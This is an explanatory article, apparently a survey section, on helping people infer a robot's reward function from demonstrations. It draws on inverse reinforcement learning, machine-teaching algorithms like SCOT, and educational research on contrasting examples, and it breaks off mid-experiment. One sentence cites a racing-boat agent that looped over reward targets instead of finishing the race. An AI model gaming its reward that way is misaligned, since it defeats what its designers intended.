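# Teaching people a robot's reward with contrasts, counterfactuals and ordered lessons

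## What it means to teach a person a robot's reward

Many robots choose their actions by maximizing a reward function, a scoring rule that adds points for some events and subtracts them for others. A person who understands the rule can often predict what the robot will do, even in places where nobody has seen it act. Researchers in reward teaching, a branch of explainable AI, look for ways to give people that understanding, mostly by showing them well-chosen examples of the robot's behavior.

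In AIhub's *Interview with Mike Lee* (2024), Michael Lee, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, explained why a delivery robot sometimes steers around mud and sometimes drives straight through it. The robot goes around a small patch because it might get stuck, but it crosses a long patch by the shortest way because going around would require a long detour. An onlooker who concludes that the robot simply avoids mud, or simply ignores it, will be wrong about one of the two patches. To be right about both, the onlooker has to know how much mud counts against the robot compared with extra distance.

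### How a reward produces behavior

At each moment the robot is in some state, which includes its position and the position of the mud. An action, such as moving one square to the left, takes it to another state. A policy is a rule that gives the robot's action in every state, and an optimal policy yields the most reward over the whole trip.

A reward is calculated from features, and each feature has a weight, which is the number of points that one unit of it adds or subtracts. In symbols, R = w·φ, where φ (the Greek letter phi) lists how much of each feature occurred, w lists the weights, and the dot means "multiply each amount by its weight and add up the results". Lee's (2024) doctoral thesis, *Improving the Transparency of Agent Decision Making to Humans Using Demonstrations*, explains the mathematics with a version of the delivery robot in which crossing mud has weight −3, recharging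 the battery +3.5 and each step −1.

Suppose the straight route to the destination takes four steps. Every route delivers the package, so only mud, recharging and steps can make one route's reward differ from another's.

| What the robot faces | Straight route | Detour | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small mud patch, two extra steps to go around | 4 steps and mud: −7 | 6 steps: −6 | Detour |
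| Wider mud patch, four extra steps to go around | 4 steps and mud: −7 | 8 steps: −8 | Through the mud |
| Recharging station, two extra steps away | 4 steps: −4 | 6 steps and a recharge: −2.5 | Detour |
| Recharging station, four extra steps away | 4 steps: −4 | 8 steps and a recharge: −4.5 | Straight on |

The weights are the same in every row. The robot will take a four-step detour that both avoids the mud and passes the station, because that route scores −4.5 and the straight route scores −7. The table might suggest that the robot never goes four steps out of its way, but that rule would also be wrong. Someone who knows the weights can predict the robot's choice even when two features interact, which is where such rules of thumb fail.

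Only the ratios between the weights matter, since doubling all three would not change any choice. Lee therefore scales them so that their squares add up to one, which turns −3, 3.5 and −1 into roughly −0.64, 0.74 and −0.21.

A policy is specific to one environment. If the mud moves, the robot needs a new policy, but it computes that policy from the same reward. Lee calls a family of environments that share their actions and reward a "domain", and teaching aims to let a person anticipate the robot's behavior anywhere in the domain. A person who knows roughly what a reward is for may still fail to anticipate that behavior. *Making Robot Policies Transparent to Humans Through Demonstrations*, a research statement by Lee, describes a simulated racing boat whose designers trained it to maximize its game score. The boat looped over reward targets instead of finishing the race quickly.

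### Working back from behavior to reward

A demonstration is one run in which a person watches the robot act optimally in one environment. If the robot takes two extra steps to avoid mud, the person can infer that the penalty for mud is at least as large as the penalty for two steps, because otherwise the robot would have gone through the mud. Inferring the reward that would make observed behavior optimal is called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Engineers usually apply it to robots that learn from people. Huang, Held and colleagues (2017) swapped the roles in *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, so that the robot acts and the person infers.

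People can learn much more about a robot's reward from some demonstrations than from others. Huang and colleagues point out that a self-driving car alone on a highway will keep its lane at the speed limit regardless of how it weighs efficiency against distance from other cars. A passenger could watch for an hour and learn nothing about that trade-off. The passenger would learn a lot from seeing the car merge just once in front of another car, or brake suddenly to merge behind it.

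Lee cites work in cognitive science suggesting that people do reason this way, and also looked at what participants in two studies wrote about their own thinking. Two coders independently sorted 47 remarks. They classed 25 and 27 of them, respectively, as reasoning about rewards (one participant guessed that yellow squares "possibly remove 2 points when crossed"), and only 7 and 9 as imitation, where the participant tried to copy or memorize the moves. The rest were unclear. This support is modest, and Lee notes that the tutorials may have led people to think about rewards by explaining the scoring first.

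Lee's studies and that of Huang and colleagues assume that the learner already knows the reward's features and has to work out only their weights, which are a few unknown numbers. Lee's participants learned what the reward counted before they saw any demonstrations. Plain colored shapes stood in for mud and batteries, so that nobody could rely on everyday knowledge that mud is bad for wheels. But a passenger in a real car isn't told which features matter. Huang and colleagues left the question of how a robot and a person might come to agree on the relevant features to future work, and Lee suspects that people who misunderstand the features will also get the weights wrong. Lee designed the methods for rewards that split cleanly into a handful of meaningful features, and tested them on small grids. It is much less clear what to tell a learner when a neural network computes the reward from quantities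 that have no everyday names.

### Measuring what the learner has learned

Researchers usually don't test learners by asking for the reward's weights, because people don't need the numbers. Huang and colleagues want users to understand the trade-offs qualitatively, well enough to anticipate the robot, whether or not they could write down the equation. Lee likewise asks for predictions. After the lesson, the learner traces the path the robot would take through each of six new environments. The environments have to be new because a learner who had merely memorized the demonstrations could otherwise do well. Lee acknowledges that prediction does not capture everything "understanding" might mean, and other researchers also ask people to explain the agent's decisions in their own words or to say what it prefers.

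There are two common ways to score the learner's predictions. The simpler one is the percentage of predicted paths that are optimal, meaning they earn as much reward as the robot's best path. The other is regret, the reward of the optimal path minus the reward of the predicted path. A regret of zero means the prediction is optimal, and higher regret is worse.

Suppose a learner gets four of the six tests right. In the fifth, the learner sends the robot through a small mud patch when a two-step detour was available, scoring −7 when −6 was possible, so the regret is 1. In the sixth, the learner sends it through mud although an equally short dry route exists, and the regret is 3. The percentage of optimal answers is 67, regardless of the size of the two mistakes. Average regret is 4 divided by 6, or about 0.67. With the scaled weights, the mistake in the sixth test has a regret of 0.64, a useful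 reference point for the results of Lee's experiments.

Whether a study finds an effect can depend on how answers are scored. Lee, Simmons and Admoni (2024), in *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency*, found that lessons that adapt to the learner lowered regret compared with lessons fixed in advance. When Lee analyzed the same answers as either right or wrong, the difference was not significant. So there is good evidence that the adaptive lessons made people's mistakes less severe, but no clear evidence that they made perfect answers more common.

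Lee chose not to divide regret by the reward of the optimal path, because the same needless mud crossing would then count as 0.60 on a short route and 0.43 on a longer one, even though the misunderstanding behind it is the same. Dividing might make sense for a traveler, because ten lost minutes matter more on a ten-minute commute than on a five-hour trip.

### Correcting a robot and deciding when to rely on it

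Lee lists several people who need to predict what a robot will do: an engineer certifying a delivery robot's navigation, a driver wondering whether the autonomous car ahead will squeeze into a crowded lane, and an owner who wants to know how much clutter a robot vacuum will tolerate. People who trust a robot too much use it where it will fail, and those who trust it too little leave a good robot idle.

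The need is even greater when the person is also the robot's teacher. *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (Habibian, Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues, 2023) describes someone who trains a robot arm to assemble a chair by showing it how to insert one leg. The teacher cannot tell whether the arm has learned to insert legs correctly or will break the next one. There is a gap between what the robot has learned and what the teacher thinks it has learned, and the teacher does not know what to correct until that gap closes. With the delivery robot, such a gap could go unnoticed for a long time. If its owner wanted a mud weight of −3 and training produced −1, the robot would behave as intended on dry ground, and the error would appear only at the first small patch of mud.

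Some evidence suggests that closing the gap helps. *Here's What I've Learned* (2021) is about robots that learn people's preferences by asking them questions.

The researchers had the robots choose questions that were informative for the robot and also showed the person what it had already learned. These robots learned as fast as robots that chose questions only for what they would learn from the answers. The people working with them could also identify which parts of the task the robot was still unsure about and judge when it was ready for use. In a survey of the wider literature, Habibian and colleagues conclude that such feedback can improve people's teaching and increase their trust. More trust is good only if the robot deserves it, which is another reason to measure people's predictions as well as their attitudes.

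### Three meanings of "counterfactual"

A counterfactual is something that did not happen, set against something that did. Researchers who explain robots use the word for three different things.

One kind of counterfactual describes a change in the situation that would have made the robot act differently, for example "Had the mud patch been wider, the robot would have driven through it." *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a survey, extends the idea from the robot's surroundings to its goals, its priorities among objectives, unexpected events and social expectations. For instance, a passenger puzzled by a self-driving taxi's long route might learn that the car is on its way to collect someone else, and that it would have taken the short route if its goal had been to drop off the current passenger. A related idea, the semifactual, describes how much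 could change without changing the outcome.

Another meaning of "counterfactual" keeps the situation fixed and changes the action or the policy. If the robot had driven straight through the small patch, it would have saved two steps but lost three points for the mud, ending up one point worse off. *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the word in this sense when it looks for alternative actions or policies that would have led to better outcomes.

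The remaining meaning depends on the learner. *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Admoni and Simmons, 2022) uses "counterfactual" for what the learner expected the robot to do. Someone who has just seen the robot take a two-step detour may expect a four-step detour around a wider patch, and be surprised when it drives through. The four-step detour is also an alternative action, but so are many paths the learner never considered. A learner who already knew the weights would have expected no detour and would not be surprised.

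### The parts of a curriculum

A curriculum for teaching a reward involves four decisions. The teacher, usually a computer program, first chooses a contrast, such as a small mud patch beside a wider one, so that the change in the robot's behavior points to a particular trade-off. It then orders the examples, perhaps starting with mud against steps, then recharging against steps, and then environments where all three features matter. Between examples, it tests the learner by asking them to predict the robot's path, and a wrong answer helps it infer what they have misunderstood. Finally, it can adapt by showing the correct path, adding a demonstration aimed at the mistake and testing again. A lesson is closed-loop if it adapts to the learner's answers and open-loop if it does not.

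## What one demonstration rules out

When a delivery robot goes around a mud patch, a viewer learns something about its reward only because the robot could have driven through the mud. Each path the robot passes up rules out some of the weights its reward might have.

### From a path to an inequality

The robot takes the path with the most reward, so its path earns at least as much as any alternative. A path's reward is w·μ, where μ (the Greek letter mu) lists how much of each feature the path contains. Subtracting the alternative's reward from the robot's gives

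w·(μ_robot − μ_alternative) ≥ 0

The learner can count the features of both paths, so only the weights are unknown. The sign means "at least" because the robot might take either path if both paths have the same reward.

In the two-step detour around a small mud patch, the robot's path has six steps and no mud, while the straight route has four steps and crosses the mud once. In the order mud, recharging, steps, the robot's counts are (0, 0, 6), the straight route's are (1, 0, 4), and the difference is (−1, 0, 2). The inequality becomes −w_mud + 2w_step ≥ 0, or w_mud ≤ 2w_step. Since steps have a negative weight, the penalty for crossing mud must be at least twice the penalty for a step. The robot's true weights of −3 for mud and −1 for steps satisfy the inequality, because 3 − 2 = 1.

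So far the learner has no upper limit on the penalty for mud, which could be two or two hundred times the penalty for a step. It gets a limit from a run in which the robot drives straight through mud instead of taking a detour that is four steps longer. The robot's counts are (1, 0, 4), the detour's are (0, 0, 8), and the difference is (1, 0, −4). This gives w_mud ≥ 4w_step, so the penalty for mud is at most four times the penalty for a step. The true penalty, three times that of a step, lies between the lower and upper limits.

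Lee and colleagues put two mud patches in the environment for this run, but the numbers are consistent only if the straight route crosses just one of them. A robot with these weights would lose 6 points by crossing both and only 4 by taking the detour, so it would go around.

In their later work on adaptive lessons, Lee and colleagues treat each inequality as a "knowledge component", one teachable fact about the reward, such as that the penalty for mud is at least twice the penalty for a step. A learner with both facts still can't tell whether the mud penalty equals 2.5 steps or 3.5. Often this doesn't matter, because a detour on a grid always adds an even number of steps. Someone who believes the value is 2.5 will correctly predict every choice between crossing one patch and going around it. The error shows up in harder cases, such as a choice between crossing three patches and taking an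 eight-step detour. The robot goes around, because it would lose 9 points in the mud, but the learner expects it to lose only 7.5 and predicts that it will drive through.

What a run shows also depends on the robot's other options. *Machine Teaching for Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Admoni and Simmons, 2021) describes an earlier version of the delivery task in which the robot could abandon the job by choosing an "exit" action. A delivery that took ten actions therefore showed that delivering was worth at least ten steps. Without the exit action, the same run would show nothing about the value of a delivery, because every sensible alternative would also end in one.

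### The weights that remain

The behavior equivalence class (BEC) of a demonstration is the set of all weights under which the demonstration is optimal. Each inequality limits the weights to a half-space, the region on one side of a plane, and the BEC is where all the half-spaces overlap.

The region has a measurable size because Lee scales the weights so that their squares add up to one. Without this scaling, infinitely many sets of weights, differing only in scale, would represent the same tradeoffs. The scaling also excludes all-zero weights, which no demonstration could rule out because they make every path optimal. With three weights, the possible rewards form the surface of a sphere of radius one. Each point on it represents a different set of tradeoffs, and a single inequality cuts the sphere in half.

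Lee measures how informative a demonstration is by the surface area of the BEC. The smaller the area, the fewer rewards could explain what the robot did. The two-step detour yields two inequalities. One is the limit on mud, and the other is that steps are not rewarding, since the robot took no unnecessary ones. Together they leave a wedge shaped like the peel on an orange segment, about 26.6 degrees wide out of 360, or 7.4% of the sphere. The straight run through mud narrows the wedge to about 12.5 degrees, or 3.5%. The wedge still reaches from one pole to the other because neither comparison involves a recharging station, so the learner can't tell whether recharging adds to the robot's reward or subtracts from it.

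### Changing one action at a time

Even a small grid has many possible paths, and comparing the robot's path with all of them would be slow. Standard IRL instead goes through the states along the robot's path, tries each of the other possible actions there, and assumes that the robot acts optimally from then on. For example, if the robot steps aside just before the mud, one alternative has it step forward into the mud and then continue by the best route. That alternative gives the limit of two steps derived above. A six-step path with four possible moves at each step needs only 6 × 3 = 18 comparisons.

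*Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Niekum, 2018) builds on a result by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell that justifies the shortcut. A policy is optimal if no single change of action, in any state, would improve it. One-action comparisons in every state therefore define the BEC of the whole policy. A single demonstration visits only some states, so its BEC is usually larger, and how much larger depends a good deal on where the demonstration starts.

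Brown and Niekum illustrate this on a grid with two rows and three columns. The robot's goal is the top-left corner, and a grey cell lies between the goal and the top-right corner. Starting from the top right, the robot can cross the grey cell or go around through three white ones. If it goes around, grey must be at least three times as bad as white. Brown and Niekum also discount the future, so that each step counts 10% less than the one before, which lowers the factor to 1 + 0.9² + 0.9³ = 2.539. That one run shows everything that matters about the policy. A run from a cell where the grey route is no shorter shows only that grey is no better than white, so color might not affect the reward at all.

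### Covering every constraint with few demonstrations

Machine teaching is the problem of finding the smallest set of examples from which a given learner will learn a given thing. Brown and Niekum point out that a learner who uses IRL doesn't need to recover the exact weights. Any weights inside the policy's BEC lead to behavior as good as the robot's, except degenerate ones that reward every state equally, so the examples only have to identify the BEC.

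The delivery robot's choices in five situations give these constraints:

| What the robot does | Its counts minus the alternative's (mud, recharging, steps) | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Takes a two-step detour around mud | (−1, 0, 2) | Mud costs at least 2 steps |
| Crosses mud to save a four-step detour | (1, 0, −4) | Mud costs at most 4 steps |
| Takes a two-step detour to recharge | (0, 1, 2) | Recharging is worth at least 2 steps |
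| Skips a station four extra steps away | (0, −1, −4) | Recharging is worth at most 4 steps |
| Takes a four-step detour that avoids mud and recharges | (−1, 1, 4) | Mud's cost and recharging's worth add up to at least 4 steps |

The counts in the last row are the sum of those for the two-step detours, so an ideal IRL learner who has seen both gains nothing from the combined one. The other four constraints together leave about 0.4% of the sphere.

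Brown and Niekum's algorithm, Set Cover Optimal Teaching (SCOT), automates this reasoning:

1. It computes the robot's optimal policy and the feature counts that follow from each action.
2. It lists the inequalities that the policy implies across all states.
3. It discards every inequality that the others already guarantee, using linear programming.
4. It generates candidate demonstrations from every starting state and works out which of the remaining inequalities each one yields.
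5. It picks the candidate that covers the most inequalities, then the one that covers the most of those still uncovered, and stops when none are left.

If one environment contained both a small mud patch and a nearby recharging station, a single run could cover two rows of the table, and SCOT would select it over two separate runs. This is efficient for a computer, but Lee notes that people could find it difficult to process demonstrations that reveal several weights at once. In the 2021 experiments, people who saw SCOT's choices predicted the robot's behavior no better than people who saw less informative runs.

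Picking the best candidate at each step does not always produce the smallest possible set, but Brown and Niekum prove a guarantee of 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. Such guarantees usually mean that if ten demonstrations could cover all the inequalities, SCOT's first ten picks will cover at least 63% of them, and it may need a few more to cover the rest. Finding the smallest set is probably impractical in general. *Optimally Teaching a Linear Behavior Cloning Agent* (2023) proves that optimal teaching is NP-hard for a related learner that copies actions instead of inferring a reward, so no known method solves every case efficiently.

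SCOT's main competitor was an earlier method by Maya Cakmak and Manuel Lopes, which repeatedly picks the demonstration that most reduces the volume of the remaining weights. Brown and Niekum compared the two on 20 random grids with eight features, using a computer as the learner. SCOT chose about 17 state-action pairs on average, and the learner then chose wrong actions in 0.7% of states. The volume method, using ten million random points to estimate each volume, stopped after about eight pairs, and the learner chose wrong actions in 19% of states. It also took nearly three hours per grid, compared with one second for SCOT.

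Volumes are hard to estimate when there are many features, and ties cause a more basic problem. Suppose the delivery robot must either cross two mud patches or take a six-step detour. Both options lose 6 points, so both are optimal, and showing both proves that a mud patch is exactly as bad as three steps. The weights that remain form a curve on the sphere. A curve has no area, so this measure implies that the learner has nothing left to learn, even though the demonstrations gave no information about recharging. SCOT avoids this mistake because it checks off constraints instead of measuring the set of weights that remains.

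SCOT's guarantee assumes that the robot makes no errors, and that the learner applies every inequality exactly and reasons only about the robot's alternatives. Someone who knows that a teacher chose the demonstration can also ask why the teacher didn't choose a different one. Brown and Niekum built a computer learner that does this. For each candidate reward, it works out which demonstrations would have taught that reward best, and it lowers the candidate's likelihood if the actual demonstrations are much more or less informative than those. In a simulated task of sorting balls into bins, this learner needed fewer demonstrations than a standard one. So a demonstration can rule out more than its inequalities do if the learner trusts that the teacher chose well.

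### Where the scores go wrong

Changing a single action is computationally convenient, but it can produce paths that no person would expect. In an example from Lee and colleagues, the robot first avoids mud and later drives through it. No reward function in the delivery domain would produce that path. Someone who thought mud was worth avoiding would expect the robot to keep avoiding it.

If the mud patch is so wide that going around it adds six steps, the robot drives straight through. To generate an alternative, standard IRL makes the robot step aside once and then act optimally. From its new position, the robot still cuts through the mud, because that takes five steps plus the 3-point penalty, or 8 points in all, while going the rest of the way around takes nine steps. The alternative path contains as much mud as the original and two more steps, so comparing them shows only that steps are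 penalized. Yet a learner who believed that mud was as bad as ten steps would have expected the full detour and would have to give up that belief on seeing the robot cross, so the demonstration teaches this learner more than its score suggests.

A demonstration's score can also be too high, because standard IRL gives it credit for every alternative action at every state. Lee and colleagues argue that people consider only a few alternatives, so they draw the alternatives from rewards the learner might currently believe in.

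One-action comparisons also worked poorly on runs that ended with the exit action. The robot exited when completing the task would have lost more reward than it gained, and the comparisons often extracted only one inequality from such a run. The run's BEC therefore covered half the sphere, so the run counted as uninformative and easy. But in pilot tests, people found exits quite hard to understand and predict. Lee suspects that they were focused on how the robot would complete the task and didn't consider whether it would. Lee dropped the exit action from later experiments.

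The area of a BEC also doesn't account for what the learner already knows. On its own, the two-step detour leaves 7.4% of the sphere, however often a teacher shows it. Lee's first method for ordering demonstrations by area therefore rated a repeat as highly as the first showing, although the repeat rules out nothing new. SCOT would not choose the repeat, since it covers no new constraint. Area can underrate a demonstration too. Without the detour before it, the straight run through mud seems almost useless, because its limit on the mud penalty, together with the fact that steps are not rewarding, leaves 46% of the sphere. But for a learner who has already seen the detour, it removes more than half of the remaining weights.

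## Why pairs of contrasting examples help people learn

The delivery robot detours around a small mud patch and drives through a wider one. An ideal IRL learner would draw the same conclusion from these two runs whether it saw them together, a week apart or in reverse order. But people may forget the first run by the time they see the second, or they may notice that the robot turned left instead of right and miss the difference in the mud's width. Educational psychologists have long studied how to arrange examples so that learners notice what matters, and some roboticists have started to borrow from their work.

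### Noticing what varies

Ference Marton, an educational researcher at the University of Gothenburg, developed the variation theory of learning. Its central idea is that people notice an aspect of something when that aspect varies and everything else stays the same. Marton and Pang (2013), in *Meanings are acquired from experiencing differences against a background of sameness*, point out that people who lived in an entirely green world could not notice that it was green.

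To explain "red" to a child, Kullberg, Ingerman and Marton (2024) would show a red cup and a green cup of the same kind, so that only the color differs. In *Planning and Analyzing Teaching*, they argue that the common method of pointing to several red things, such as a cup, a sock and a ball, isn't enough, because a child who has never noticed color can't see what the objects share.

In the theory's terms, color is an aspect, and red and green are values of it. An aspect is critical if learners need to notice it to understand the lesson but haven't yet. Other aspects are superficial, and sometimes the lesson is that an aspect doesn't matter. For example, many children think that longer arms make an angle bigger. In three classes that Kullberg and colleagues discuss, only 6%, 26% and 40% of the pupils could separate the size of an angle from the length of its arms. A teacher can help by drawing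 a large angle with short arms beside a small angle with long ones.

When the delivery robot reaches mud, the critical aspect is how many steps the detour adds, and the length of the whole trip makes no difference. On a ten-step route, driving through a small patch scores −13 and going around it scores −12, so the robot takes the detour, just as it does on a four-step route. But a viewer could easily suppose that two extra steps matter less on a long trip, since many people think about their own journeys that way.

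Teachers can't identify critical aspects from the subject alone, because they depend on what learners overlook. Kullberg and colleagues describe an eighth-grader who knew which of several equations had the steepest slope but matched it to one of the flatter lines. People say a tower leans more the further it is from upright, and the student had apparently judged the lines the same way. The teachers discovered this by studying the student's answers.

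### Four steps with the delivery robot

Booth, Sharma and colleagues presented variation theory to roboticists as a sequence of four steps in *Revisiting Human-Robot Teaching and Learning Through the Lens of Human Concept Learning* (2022). The table applies these steps to the delivery robot.

| Step | What stays the same | What varies | What the learner sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Everything | Nothing | The robot goes around the same small mud patch several times |
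| Contrast | The trip and the surroundings | The width of the patch | The robot goes around when the detour adds two steps, and drives through when it adds four |
| Generalization | A detour of two extra steps | The length of the trip, its direction and the surroundings | The robot goes around every time |
| Fusion | The robot's reward | Everything in the environment | The robot takes a four-step detour that avoids mud and also passes a recharging station |

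Repetition adds no new constraint on the reward, and Kullberg and colleagues don't include it among their patterns of variation. But it gives people a second look and shows that the robot's choice was not an accident. Booth and colleagues mention a system for correcting a robot's movements in which users benefited most from being able to watch and rewatch the movements.

In the contrast step, only the width of the patch changes, so the width must be the reason the robot behaves differently. The generalization step then shows that the same rule holds on long and short trips. The fusion step prepares the learner for real deliveries, where mud, distance and recharging stations all vary at once.

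The order matters because someone who begins with generalization might watch the robot avoid small patches in a dozen places and conclude that it always avoids mud, and every further example would strengthen the mistake. If the contrast comes first, the learner has to give up that rule as soon as the robot drives through the wider patch.

Whether two examples form a contrast depends on what the learner is supposed to notice. The two mud patches are a contrast if the lesson is about the length of the detour. If the lesson is about the robot's policy, the same two runs are a generalization, because the policy stays the same while the environment changes. A contrast would then require a second robot that behaves differently in the same environment. Booth and colleagues use both descriptions for different studies. They acknowledge that the theory doesn't determine how to divide a robot's behavior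 into aspects, and that designers will have to experiment.

### Keeping the background constant

Marton and Pang describe an earlier study in which five primary school classes in Hong Kong held auctions to learn that prices depend on both demand and supply. The teachers changed how much money the pupils had and how many items were for sale. In four classes, the kind of item also changed. The share of pupils in those classes who used both demand and supply to explain prices rose from about 6% to about 15%. In the class where the item stayed the same, it rose from 10% to 62%.

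The classes may have differed in other ways, and the researchers explained the results only after seeing them. Marton and Pang therefore built the difference into two versions of a computer game and randomly assigned 78 ten-year-olds to play one of them. Both versions had four rounds, with the same changes in money and in the number of items. In one version, the goods for sale were always boxes of candy. In the other, they changed each round, from snacks to soft drinks, balls and finally decorations. The number of children who gave the full explanation rose from 5 to 16 out of 40 with candy throughout, and from 5 to 6 out of 38 with changing goods.

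The labels on the goods didn't affect the prices, so this is good evidence that irrelevant changes can hide relevant ones. The size of the effect is less certain because the groups may not have been equally ready to learn. Before the game, 13 of the 38 children who would see changing goods gave reasons unrelated to economics, compared with 6 of the 40 in the other group. For the delivery robot, the result suggests that a teacher who wants people to notice the width of a mud patch shouldn't redraw the rest of the map at the same time.

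Marton and Pang report an experiment that compared contrast with many examples of the same thing for teaching people the tones of Cantonese, where a change of pitch can change a word's meaning. Learners distinguished the tones better after hearing the same syllable in different tones than after hearing different syllables in the same tone.

Marton and Pang accept that contrast only makes learning more likely. Some children learned from the game with changing goods, and more than half of those who saw only candy did not give the full explanation afterwards. Marton and Pang also note that learners can supply variation from memory. For example, someone who watches the delivery robot go around mud can imagine it driving through.

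The best arrangement also depends on what learners already understand. Pang and Marton (2013), in *Interaction between the learners’ initial grasp of the object of learning*, gave economics students texts about the price of face masks in Hong Kong during the SARS epidemic. In one study, some students read about changes in demand and changes in supply separately before combining them, while others read about both at once from the start. The first group did better. In a second study, one set of materials worked well only for students who started with a better grasp of the topic, and a different set worked equally well only for those with a weaker grasp. A learner who already knows that the robot weighs mud against distance might similarly gain little from a pair of runs designed to show that tradeoff.

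### Lining up two examples

Dedre Gentner, a psychologist at Northwestern University, has studied how people compare two things. They match the parts that play the same role in each, a process called structural alignment. In the two mud runs, a viewer would match the starting points with each other, and do the same for the patches and the robot's paths. Differences between matched parts, such as the widths of the two patches, are called alignable differences and tend to stand out. A fountain in only one environment would be a nonalignable difference, because nothing in the other environment corresponds to it.

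This implies, surprisingly, that people should find it easier to name a difference between similar things than between dissimilar ones. Gentner and Markman tested this in 1994, in *Structural Alignment in Comparison*, with 32 students and 40 pairs of words. Half the pairs were similar, such as "hotel" and "motel", and half were dissimilar, such as "magazine" and "kitten". The students had five minutes to write down one difference for as many pairs as they could, starting with the easiest. On average, they did so for 11.4 similar pairs and only 5.9 dissimilar ones. Almost all the gap came from alignable differences, such as hotels being expensive and motels cheap.

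The students might simply have been drawn to the similar pairs, so in a second experiment Gentner and Markman gave 24 students only similar pairs and another 24 only dissimilar pairs. The gap shrank, but students with similar pairs still averaged 18.4 differences, compared with 13.8 for those with dissimilar pairs.

In *Rapid Learning in a Children's Museum via Analogical Comparison*, Gentner, Levine and colleagues (2015) tested whether comparing model buildings helps children discover that a diagonal brace keeps a building from wobbling. The participants were 110 children aged six to eight who were visiting a museum in Chicago. One group compared two models that were identical except that one had diagonal pieces where the other had horizontal ones. A second group compared a braced and an unbraced model that also differed in width, and one of the two had beams sticking out. Both groups guessed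 which building was stronger and then wiggled the models to find out. A third group saw no models.

Later, each child received a beam and tried to fix a wobbly frame. Children who had compared the closely matched buildings were more likely than children in the other two groups to place the beam diagonally. According to Northwestern University's *Wobbly no more* (2015), over 80% of the eight-year-olds in the closely matched group succeeded, compared with 60% of those who saw the less similar buildings. Eight-year-olds with no training did no better than chance, which was 50%.

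The closely matched pair had no such advantage when the children built a skyscraper with their families. Of the 91 children the researchers could observe on video, 8 who had seen the closely matched buildings added a diagonal brace by themselves, compared with 12 who had seen the less similar buildings and 2 who had no training. So both comparisons seem to have helped during free play, but close matching gave an extra benefit only in the repair task. The repair task is probably the better test of what each child knew, because parents helped build the skyscrapers.

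Examples are easier to align when they are side by side, because viewers can look back and forth between matching parts. If viewers see one run after the other, they have to compare the second with their memory of the first. Booth and colleagues cite an experiment in which mathematics students learned more about both procedures and the ideas behind them when they compared examples side by side rather than one after another.

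A display can also do some of the matching for the viewer. *Supporting Co-Adaptive Machine Teaching through Human Concept Learning and Cognitive Theories* (Gebreegziabher, Yang and colleagues, 2025) presents Mocha, a tool for people who teach a computer to classify text. Mocha takes a sentence the person has already labeled and generates similar sentences that may need a different label. It prints the unchanged words in gray and the changed words in black. In a study with 18 participants, people labeled text more efficiently with Mocha and reported that they understood the computer's behavior better. The study did not involve robots, but a display of two robot paths could use the same technique, fading the stretches they share and highlighting the place where they separate.

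### Comparing examples before hearing the explanation

A teacher with a good contrast pair still has to decide when to explain it. Daniel Schwartz and John Bransford, then at Vanderbilt University, studied "contrasting cases", examples that learners analyze to find the distinctions that matter. In *A Time for Telling* (1998), they proposed that this analysis prepares students to learn from a later text or lecture. Lecturers often assume that their audience can already make certain distinctions. Students who can't make them may remember the words without understanding what they refer to.

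Schwartz and Bransford gave students simplified data from classic psychology experiments and asked them to invent graphs showing the patterns. Other students summarized a chapter that explained the same experiments. Both groups then heard the same lecture. The students who had worked with the data learned more from the lecture and were better at applying it to new situations.

Schwartz, Chase and colleagues (2011), in *Practicing versus inventing with contrasting cases*, later compared telling adolescents about physics concepts before and after they solved problems. They concluded that telling students the concepts and procedures first can keep them from learning the underlying structure, so they do poorly on new kinds of problems. A student who has the formula can get the right answers without asking what the cases have in common.

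In a lesson about the delivery robot, the teacher would show the two mud patches side by side and ask the learner to explain the robot's behavior. The teacher would then state that the penalty for crossing mud is larger than the penalty for two steps and smaller than the penalty for four. The learner would still need to know beforehand, as Lee's participants did, what the reward depends on.

### What 35 robot studies left out

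Booth and colleagues used variation theory and Gentner's work on analogy to review 35 papers about people who teach robots or learn how robots behave. Some were about summarizing a robot's policy or correcting what people believe about it. Others covered people who train robots by giving feedback, choosing between two behaviors or correcting a movement. Booth and colleagues found elements of both theories throughout, although none of the papers' researchers had set out to apply them. None of the papers followed the full sequence of repetition, contrast, generalization and fusion.

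Several of the methods began with fusion, so people had to make sense of a robot while everything around it varied. Others started with generalization. For example, Huang and colleagues' self-driving car demonstrations kept the car's objective the same and varied the traffic. Anca Dragan and Siddhartha Srinivasa showed people a robot arm moving toward many different goals, then asked them to pick out its movement from three choices. The alternatives would have made a useful contrast during the lesson, but people saw them only in the test.

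Booth and colleagues also found that researchers rarely made examples as easy to compare as they could have. Some methods for comparing two robots choose the most revealing moments for each robot separately, so a viewer sees the two robots in different situations. Some studies of people's preferences showed pairs of video clips that began and ended in different places. In another study, the published figures overlaid the robot's possible paths, but participants watched the paths one at a time and had to remember them. The researchers acknowledged this as a limitation.

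Two studies in the review came closer to testing the theory. In both, people pushed a robot arm to correct its path. The arm learned more from the corrections when it adjusted one feature of its objective at a time than when it adjusted all of them together. These results concern the robot's learning, though, and Booth and colleagues could only suggest that people would benefit in the same way.

The review shows that researchers had neglected these methods, but it can't show that using them would have improved people's predictions. In MIT's *How to help humans understand robots*, Serena Booth said that researchers rarely show people what a robot would not do, because doing so seems counterintuitive. She also described plans to rebuild some of the experiments with the theories in mind.

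### A test with a robot arm

In one such experiment, reported in *Varying How We Teach* (2023), Horter, Glassman, Booth and colleagues tested whether contrast would help people predict unnatural movements. Dragan and Srinivasa had found that watching many examples helped people predict humanlike movements but did much less for unnatural ones.

The researchers programmed a robot arm with three motion planners, which are programs that decide how the arm moves from one position to another. One planner produced natural, humanlike motion. The other two turned the joints one at a time, one starting at the wrist and the other at the shoulder. Participants recruited online had to learn to recognize the wrist-first motion, which the researchers considered the least intuitive.

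Horter and colleagues removed eight people who failed attention checks, which left 18 participants who had no teaching, 19 who saw only correct motions and 21 who saw contrasts. The correct-only group watched 14 videos of the wrist-first motion, each ending at a different target. The contrast group also watched 14 videos, one pair for each of seven targets. Each pair showed the wrist-first and shoulder-first motions side by side, with a label showing which was correct.

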